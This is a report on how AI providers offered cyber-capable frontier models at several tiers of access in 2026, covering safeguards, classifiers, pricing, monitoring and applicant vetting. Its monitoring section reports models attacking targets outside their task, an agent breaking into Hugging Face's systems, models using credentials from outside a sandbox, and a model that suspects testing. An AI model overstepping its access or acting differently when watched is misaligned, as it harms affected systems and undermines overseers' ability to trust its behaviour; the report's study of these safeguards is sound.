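# Tiered access to frontier AI models: who qualifies, who decides, and whether the criteria can be public

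## Why providers began to restrict their strongest models

Under tiered access, a company offers the public one version of an artificial intelligence model and offers people or organisations it has approved another, usually with fewer restrictions. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading makers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), all adopted some form of tiered access, chiefly for cybersecurity. Their models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that the companies no longer wanted to sell the full ability to every customer.

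A provider is the company that develops a model and sells or grants access to it, and a tier is one level of access, with its own models, safeguards and conditions. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse, reroute or report risky requests. Many of them rely on a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those that look dangerous. Anthropic's Fable 5, a model for the general public, has safeguards that catch some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology and send them to a different model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. In vetting, a provider or a government checks applicants to decide whether they may enter a tier. Metering is control over how much of a capability each approved user gets, through prices, credits, quotas and limits on where they may use it. An approved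 user who cannot afford to run the model has no access in practice.

### The dual-use problem

Security researchers look for flaws by trying to break things. They may attack a server to test its defences, and the same methods can be used in malicious attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Such an ability is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm.

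The text of a request often does not show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A defender (someone who protects systems that they own or have permission to test) types this in order to patch the flaws or report them privately to whoever maintains the software. An attacker who has obtained somebody else's code can type the same words. No classifier can separate the two from the wording alone, because they differ in who owns the code and what the person will do with the answer, and the message contains neither fact. Some requests are easier to judge. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with stealing credentials, for instance, because hardly anyone asks for that in good faith.

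This ambiguity mattered less while models were weak. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that, by the company's own count, its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. In these exercises, a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. By the end of April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had run two newer models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that no model had finished it before Mythos.

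The figures from November 2026 are larger again. OpenAI says its researchers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It says they also built working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software underlying many servers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the 81 flaws as high severity, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. The Linux exploits help only an attacker who already has ordinary access to the machine. Even so, few providers would want to give such a tool to people they don't know.

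A provider in this position can refuse everyone, serve everyone, or decide by who is asking.

Refusing everyone is the easiest rule to run, and defenders pay for it. In August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described defenders meeting high refusal rates across the frontier models. On a set of advanced security requests that OpenAI put together for its own testing, the ordinary version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model completed just 1.5 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). (The set covers such things as bypassing authentication, so it measures the hard end of the work and not everyday code review.)

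Refusal also restricts only the provider's own customers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on how AI developers could favour cyber defence, lists the ways around it. Attackers can use open-weight models from just behind the frontier, whose parameters anyone can download. They can also steal a model or, if they work for a state intelligence service, build one. The report calls the result an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become steadily more exposed to attackers who use AI while the people defending them go without it. Hospital IT departments, for example, mostly have neither the staff nor the money to find an alternative when they are refused.

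Giving everyone access avoids the overhang, and *Asymmetry by Design* recommends roughly that for modest capabilities. Stronger capabilities help attackers sooner than defenders, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a fix and get every user to install it. Many defenders also lack the expertise to use the new tools at all.

The remaining option is to decide by who is asking, since the text of a request doesn't show the person's intentions. An identity check doesn't show them either, but it gives the provider some evidence, because an established security firm is more likely than an anonymous account to want an exploit for a legitimate test. If the provider guesses wrong, it also knows whose access to cut off.

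### Structured access and differential access

The idea of restricting access to AI models predates the models that made it urgent. When Shevlane (2022) wrote *Structured Access* at Oxford, AI researchers were mostly debating which models and code to release and which to hold back. Shevlane thought this approach was limited because "how to" information has both good and harmful uses, and no amount of it lets a person do only the good things. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Publishers also cannot take a file back later or stop recipients from passing it on.

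Shevlane's alternative treats a model as both a file and a tool. A provider can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the tool over the internet, which he compares to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Controls on use govern who may use the system and for what, and the provider can build them into the model or into the procedure around it. For example, a company that does not want its model making medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data or turn away applicants who want the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these limits, for example by retraining a copy. The controls on use achieve little without them, which is why tiered access works for models that stay on the provider's servers but fails for open-weight ones.

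Shevlane's chapter already described much of what providers did in 2026: separate tiers for different kinds of user, monitoring, blocking people who break the rules, and quotas on the number of queries, which are an early form of metering. It also raises the obvious objection that the scheme hands power to companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as shops apply the legal drinking age. He adds that open release does not distribute this power, because each user gains the freedom to use the technology but no say over how anyone else uses it. This second reply seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't much help an applicant whom a company has turned away. The first has held up less well. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank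 written after the events of June 2026, found that standards for access were fragmented and that companies were setting them ad hoc.

Structured access aims to prevent harm. *Asymmetry by Design* proposed "differential access", which would also give defenders an advantage over attackers by shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber abilities. The paper criticized developers for considering what a capability could do in the wrong hands but not which defenders could safely use it.

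The report sketches how this might work for a developer whose model can find complex flaws in code. The developer would pick a goal, such as reducing flaws in popular open-source libraries, and select security researchers and open-source developers who can help achieve it. They would get the model before the public does. If they find and fix the flaws first, an attacker who gets the same model six months later will find less to exploit.

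How tightly to restrict access depends on the model. For low-risk abilities, the report suggests "Promote Access", which can go as far as releasing the model openly and encouraging people to adopt it. For medium-risk abilities, "Manage Access" adds identity checks and finer controls. "Deny by Default" covers abilities that would give many people the offensive power of a nation state. It limits access to a select few defenders or, at the extreme, to the developer and governments. The choice also depends on how securely a defender can handle the tool and how much the rest of society relies on that defender. In general, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get it, so small businesses tend to be excluded. To partly offset this, the report suggests favouring defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security contractors.

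### From proposal to practice

Providers, and then the US government, put versions of these ideas into effect within nine months of 2026.

- 5 February: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that makes stronger cyber capabilities depend on identity and trust.
- 7 April: Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* opens, with early use of Claude Mythos Preview for selected companies and maintainers of critical software.
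- May: OpenAI launches Daybreak, a security platform with three levels of access, as CyberScoop reported.
- 2 June: the White House publishes an executive order that foresees a voluntary government preview of certain models before release, by RUSI's account.
- 12 June: the US Commerce Secretary orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends it for all customers, RUSI records.
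- 10 August: OpenAI divides Daybreak into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced work such as exploit testing.
- 5 November: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved Red customers, as Shao reported.

Shao adds that Google, through its Fairwind Program, has begun to offer vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber guardrails.

RUSI sees these restrictions as the consolidation of an earlier practice. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages and shared it with chosen partners, citing the risk of disinformation. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because OpenAI released smaller versions first, which were worse at everything, and had no control over a version once it was out. Tiered access only partly resembles a staged release, since it can keep users on different levels of access for as long as the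 provider likes rather than just delaying public access.

It is uncertain whether the separation gives defenders much time. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a "head start" for defenders, but within a month Axios reported, based on the British test results, that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. With only ten runs per model, a difference between two and three successes could easily be chance. A rival company having a similar model also doesn't mean that attackers have one, particularly as OpenAI kept the more permissive versions of GPT-5.5 for verified users. But the episode does show that no single provider controls how long a head start lasts.

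Access to a model does not by itself make an organisation safer. A later Lawfare article by the team that wrote *Asymmetry by Design* contrasted Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's wider distribution and found that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into defence at the organisations most in need. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, calls the two programmes important but limited in scope and argues that the federal government should lead a larger effort. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that AI has not changed the underlying formula, in which bugs create openings that defenders must find and patch, and that there are more effective strategies than tiering access to the best tools.

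The disagreement is largely about whether defenders are held back more by finding flaws or by fixing them. Early access to a strong model helps a great deal if finding flaws is the main obstacle, but if fixing them is, a longer list helps only as fast as people can work through it. OpenAI's November release gives some support to both sides. The model found flaws that years of expert inspection had missed, and the company sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings at once, with proposed patches that people still have to review and install.

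Providers have commercial motives as well as safety ones. Shao reports that OpenAI regards security products as an important way to win business customers. The research firm Gartner expects the market for AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. Axios wrote that selective access lets both OpenAI and Anthropic keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still charge for them. The companies are therefore choosing customers when they choose among applicants, though the risk is no less real. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

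RUSI objects more to tiers without accountability than to tiers as such. It asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. These questions are hard to avoid once access depends on who is asking. A tiered system has to settle who qualifies for the stronger versions and on what evidence. It also has to settle who decides, given that companies run the programmes but the US government has shown that it can interrupt them overnight. A further question is how much of the criteria a provider can publish without helping the people it most wants to keep out to gain access.

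## How one model is offered at several levels of access

A provider restricts a model once it passes a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the provider or a government requires stronger protections. The provider then has to turn one trained model into several products that behave differently for different customers. OpenAI and Anthropic do this differently, but both also use prices, network rules and monitoring to control what a customer can do after approval.

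### Capability thresholds

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework's top level is "Critical", and "High" is the one below it, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that a model rated High in cybersecurity could help with tasks ranging from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026 and later put GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level.

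A Critical model has to manage without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, with no human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

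On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

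That is strong evidence of skill, but the published examples cover only browsers and an operating system. OpenAI is using its own judgement when it generalizes from these to "many" critical systems.

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, after delaying parts of its development and strengthening the safeguards. The threshold determines how strong the safeguards must be, but customers in some access tiers can work with fewer of them.

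Anthropic uses an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as its threshold for restricting access. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that a general release of any model as capable as Mythos Preview would risk helping people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. Anthropic therefore developed Claude Fable, a line of models with extra safeguards, for general release. The company can easily apply this threshold because it can run both models side by side. An outsider without access to Mythos Preview would find it hard to tell whether another model meets it.

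### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the 5.2 versions, released on 9 November, the same way. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos.

They differ in their classifiers. Fable's block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing exploits or penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weak points), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests instead, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Both are less capable than Fable. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's apps told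 users about the switch. Its API, which customers' own software uses to call the model, blocked the request by default, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported.

Ordinary programming can look like security work, so it matters how often the classifiers intervene. According to The Decoder, they did not intervene in over 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions. In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but the drop in blocks can't confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers had become laxer. Checking the claim would also require data on how many harmful requests get through.

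Fable customers should lose very little outside the restricted fields. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

Because the safeguards are separate from the model, Anthropic can loosen them on other models too. Security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as on Mythos. Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme by running it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, checks changes for new ones and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product sets the task in advance, which presumably leaves less room for misuse than letting users write any prompt.

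### A model trained to refuse less

A model may still refuse a defender's request after the classifiers are removed, because OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests. Those refusals are part of the model itself, so nobody can switch them off for one customer, and OpenAI trains another model to get rid of them.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows both layers with one example. The company asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered something harmless, such as a tool that checks which version a site is running. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, but when OpenAI asked it to test the exploit against a live server, it declined and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the separately trained model, used the exploit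 to break into a test server and returned details of its system.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Its successors also have extra skills. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, the company added training in finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of Astra that OpenAI trained to find flaws, test how an attacker could use them and help write the fixes.

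Anthropic can adjust a classifier without retraining a model, and both groups of customers get each new model at the same time. OpenAI has to train each Cyber model further, so approved customers may have to wait. OpenAI began selling Astra in September and released GPT-6 Cyber in November.

### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI combines both methods in Daybreak. The table follows OpenAI's help page as of 30 November 2026. "Reduced refusals" is the company's term for the looser safeguards that approved users receive.

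| | Standard (no approval, or Daybreak switched off) | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled research into flaws |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
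| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already have it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

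As an exception, people with Blue access whose organisation also has Red approval can get reduced refusals on Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, but not on the GPT-6.2 models.

Blue gives customers less additional access on the newest models. A Blue customer gets looser safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, but an organisation with Blue alone gets the same version of Astra as the public. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that a small group of testers would start using Astra for advanced security work and that access through Blue would follow. Three months later, Blue provided that access only inside organisations with Red approval. This affects individuals most, because they can apply for Blue but not for Red.

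The same lag affects customers who use OpenAI's models through another company's cloud. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Daybreak Blue runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and Daybreak Red on GPT-5.6-Cyber, both of which are a generation behind.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a software company's security team wants to use GPT-6 Cyber to find out whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the company's own server. The company first needs approval for Daybreak Red, which depends on the checks and contract terms covered in the next section. It then needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI verifies the company's security setup before granting access.

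After approval, an owner of the company's account still has to turn on Daybreak Red for a particular project, which can't be the default project that every new account starts with. The team's software must use that project's key. For staff who sign in through ChatGPT, the owner grants access by role and can limit it to the security team, for example. OpenAI tells companies to keep these projects internal. A company whose own product runs on OpenAI's models must not route its customers' requests through Daybreak.

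The team also has to request the looser safeguards each time. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a switch turns them on, and it is off by default. In the API, the request has to name the model and include a field that selects Daybreak Red. Selecting Red doesn't change the model, so a team that forgets to name GPT-6 Cyber won't get it. OpenAI's shortcut name for the newest Red model won't select it either, because the shortcut defaults to GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*.

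All these switches make it harder to use the permissive version by accident. An employee drafting an email, or an automated agent on an unrelated job, gets the ordinary safeguards even at an approved company.

The remaining safeguards then apply to the request. OpenAI uses classifiers on the system as a whole, including some that read the model's internal activity as well as the text, and it can set a stricter limit for accounts it considers risky. If the classifiers allow the request, the model may still refuse it, though a Cyber model refuses far less often. Some blocks apply even to Red customers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* mentions limits on requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure and essential services.

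An approved request can also stop halfway. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra-class models that checks for unauthorised actions. In ChatGPT or Codex, it may pause the work for the user to review the next step, while in the API the task ends. OpenAI admits that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### Refusal rates and skill

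OpenAI's main evidence that the tiers differ is its own test of advanced security requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards completed 1.5 per cent of the requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3 per cent.

Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed just 2.0 per cent of the test, barely more than the public version. Blue removes the classifiers but leaves the trained refusals, which seem to block almost everything in this test. The test covers only difficult tasks, so Blue may still be useful for easier ones, but a customer who needs help with the difficult tasks gets almost nothing from it.

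These percentages don't measure skill, because a model that refuses a request scores the same as one that tries and fails. The sixtyfold increase after OpenAI retrained GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't mean the model became sixty times better at security. In tests that both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber attempted, each did better on some. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym and at judging how serious a new flaw was. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's shorter reports. It also did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

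The evidence of greater capability is stronger for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says the model outperformed Astra on most security tasks, even counting only those Astra attempted. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for Astra and 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*. If refusals did not lower Astra's score, about 10 of the 16 points between the two Cyber models come from the stronger general model underneath, and about 6 from the specialised training.

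Refusals explain nearly all of another result, from a test called RemoteExploitBench. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every one. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test must have had only about twenty.

Scores on tests with the same name are not always comparable. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym. Its successor's reported score is only 32.1 per cent, yet OpenAI says the successor is better at this test. The likely reason for the discrepancy is that by August OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to its own new, more tightly secured setup. Anthropic adds a similar warning to its table of results, where Mythos 5.2 has 76.3 per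 cent on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Cyber has 61 per cent. The two companies' models faced different tasks, so the table can't show which model is better.

The figures for OpenAI's Cyber models all come from the company, and there are few outside checks. Mozilla confirmed that the Firefox flaws were real and serious. Irregular, a security testing firm, worked with OpenAI to measure the general model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results support the claim that the underlying models are improving quickly, but they don't verify the 95 per cent figure or show how much an approved customer gains over an unapproved one.

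### Prices, credits and quotas

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic listed Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A faster mode costs twice as much. Fable 5.2 has the same prices, so customers pay nothing extra per token for the restricted version. Both are cheaper than the previous release, Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

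OpenAI charges much more for its restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, than for the general GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a directory entry that takes its prices from OpenAI's model page. C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas* gives the same prices.

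To see what this means for a customer, take a scan of a large body of code that reads 500 million tokens and writes 20 million. On GPT-6 Cyber the reading costs 500 × $20 = $10,000 and the writing costs 20 × $100 = $2,000, for a total of $12,000. The same token counts on Mythos 5.2 would cost $4,000 + $800 = $4,800, or $9,600 in the faster mode. (In practice the counts would differ, since models split text differently and some of them reason at greater length before they answer.)

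Customers can pay less by caching input. An agent that looks for flaws tends to read the same files repeatedly, and OpenAI charges only $2 per million tokens for cached input. Storing text in the cache costs $25 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $50 for 12 hours. Suppose the 500 million tokens are 100 million tokens of code that the model reads five times, and that the storage price replaces the normal price of the first reading. With 12-hour storage, the scan then costs $5,000 for the first reading, $800 for the other four and $2,000 for the output, or $7,800 in all. OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-6 Cyber through Batch, its discounted service for large jobs that can wait.

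Providers can also ration use with credits. The Decoder reported that Anthropic required usage credits for Fable 5 from 23 June 2026 and planned to return the model to ordinary subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity. The credits held down public demand and had little to do with safety. OpenAI has used credits to widen access, giving API credits to selected maintainers of important open-source projects. It has also announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

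Customers can't pay to exceed quotas. A single request to GPT-6 Cyber can contain at most 922,000 input tokens and return at most 128,000, so the scan above would take at least 543 requests. OpenAI also limits the number of customers. It first opened GPT-6 Cyber to a select group and planned to add the remaining Red customers over the following weeks. On the same day, it made GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Red customers, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

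### Network limits and monitoring

By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. If someone steals a customer's key and uses it from another network, the request fails. This doesn't stop someone who has broken into the customer's network, or an employee who misuses the model from that network.

Monitoring is meant to catch some of those cases. A classifier that looks at one request at a time can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces, so OpenAI has extended its checks across several conversations, with closer attention to high-risk users. It also searches for abuse after it has happened. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added checks for actions the user doesn't have permission to take. It tested its safeguards with Dragos, an industrial security firm, on sequences of requests that went from mapping a network to taking data or interfering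 with devices, and then refined the safeguards.

The monitors watch the model as well as the customer. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI has since built a test that tempts a model to attack something outside its task. In runs without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so 0.07 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber 5.51 per cent. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Most of the scenarios could not be solved from inside it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

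Those are large improvements if the models behave the same way outside tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and says this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. Enter.co reported that Fouad Matin, who is responsible for cyber preparedness at OpenAI, has acknowledged the same worry about GPT-6 Cyber.

Monitoring after the event requires a record, which security firms often don't want to leave because their prompts may contain a client's source code or details of an unfixed flaw. Many business customers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. OpenAI requires such customers to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It plans to replace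 this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the records on the customer's own systems and run Anthropic's automated monitoring there. Until that is ready, eligible security customers who already have zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if one of them misuses the model.

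## Admission by application: OpenAI's checks and contract terms

These controls apply to customers whom OpenAI has already approved. Individuals, organisations and governments each have their own way to apply, and OpenAI reviews every request before it grants access. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee a company access to Daybreak.

Applicants can check some requirements themselves before applying, such as whether they own the right kind of security key. OpenAI judges the rest and has published little about how it does so.

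### Individuals

An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, and turn on Advanced Account Security, an OpenAI setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. One of them must be a hardware security key, a small physical device that connects to a computer or phone. Applicants can start identity verification only after finishing the plan and account-security steps.

The identity check ties the account to a real person, and the physical key makes it hard for anyone else to take over the account. Attackers sometimes steal passwords through fake login pages. Passkeys, which replace the password with a secret stored on a device, largely prevent this, but phones and password managers often copy them between devices. OpenAI therefore wants a passkey that can't leave the physical key. The key needs current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for signing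 in, and must send OpenAI signed information about its model when the user registers it. Two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120, currently don't qualify.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June. In August, it announced that every individual Daybreak account would need a hardware key from 1 September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. People with existing access had until 1 October.

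The rules are awkward for people who use OpenAI's products through their jobs. Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts managed by an employer or linked to a web domain that a company has claimed. A researcher with such an account has to apply from a personal one or persuade the employer to apply. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace who want individual access still need the setting and the key, and they have to contact OpenAI support if they can't turn the setting on.

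An individual whose application is approved gets Daybreak Blue. Some individuals may have Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for this exception, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it chooses who gets it.

### Organisations

Any employee can start an organisation's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One application covers the API, ChatGPT and Codex. The form, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, warns that wrong or incomplete answers may delay the application or lead to its rejection. Applicants must also be willing to answer more questions before and after they get access. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do and the account it expects to use.

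According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, after the form is submitted, Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact named in it and asks for a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of an identity check. On an earlier version of the form, OpenAI describes this step as a check of the person's ID and basic company information. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks", but doesn't say what they involve. Finally, it decides whether the organisation qualifies for Blue, Red or both, and emails the administrator once the account is ready.

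Approval for Blue doesn't count towards Red, which needs a separate decision. An organisation with Red access must have its staff sign in through single sign-on, a login system the employer controls. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. OpenAI officials said the model came with additional identity and account security requirements, according to CyberScoop reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

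OpenAI checks an individual's security key electronically and rejects key models it can't verify. In its May announcement, it allowed organisations to attest instead that their single sign-on resists phishing. That is a sensible concession to large companies, which can't easily rebuild their login systems for one supplier. But it means that OpenAI relied on organisations to tell the truth, with the contract as its remedy if they didn't.

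### Governments

In April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated an earlier cyber model to about 50 federal cyber defence practitioners in Washington. At the time, government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers, a source told Axios (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). On 30 April OpenAI published a plan to extend its cyber programme to defenders from federal, state and local government, including those who protect public health systems and emergency management, Infosecurity Magazine reported (*OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*).

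Governments now have their own application, and the first question on the form for organisations is whether the applicant is a government entity or is applying in direct support of work for one. A private contractor may therefore have to answer yes.

OpenAI has added three contract terms for this route, which it calls Government Trusted Access for Cyber. The work must support an approved government mission, a government environment or "government-validated protected infrastructure". Users may not carry out offensive operations, so an army unit couldn't use this access to break into an enemy's network. The access also doesn't cover general corporate security or the development of commercial products. A defence manufacturer given access to help protect a ministry's network couldn't use it to protect its own email servers.

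OpenAI doesn't define "government-validated" or say who has to do the validating and what evidence would show it. It also doesn't list separate checks for government applicants, so it is unclear whether they are still vetted the same way as companies.

### The four published factors

OpenAI names four things it considers when deciding what access to approve. It introduces them with "such as", so the list may not be complete.

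| Factor | What an applicant can check in advance | What OpenAI has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Identity and trust verification" | Age, identity, account security, basic company details | What makes a verified person or company trustworthy |
| "Risk considerations" | Almost nothing | Which risks count, and how heavily |
| "Intended use case" | Whether the work is defensive, internal and on systems the applicant owns or may test | Whether the description is believable and the work justifies the access |
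| "Ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" | Nothing | Whose work protects enough other people |

Applicants must meet every condition they can check, but meeting them all doesn't guarantee admission. Two people with the same documents and the same security key could therefore get different answers, and neither could work out why from the published factors. OpenAI doesn't say how it weighs these factors, so an applicant can't tell, for instance, whether a project's usefulness can make up for its risk.

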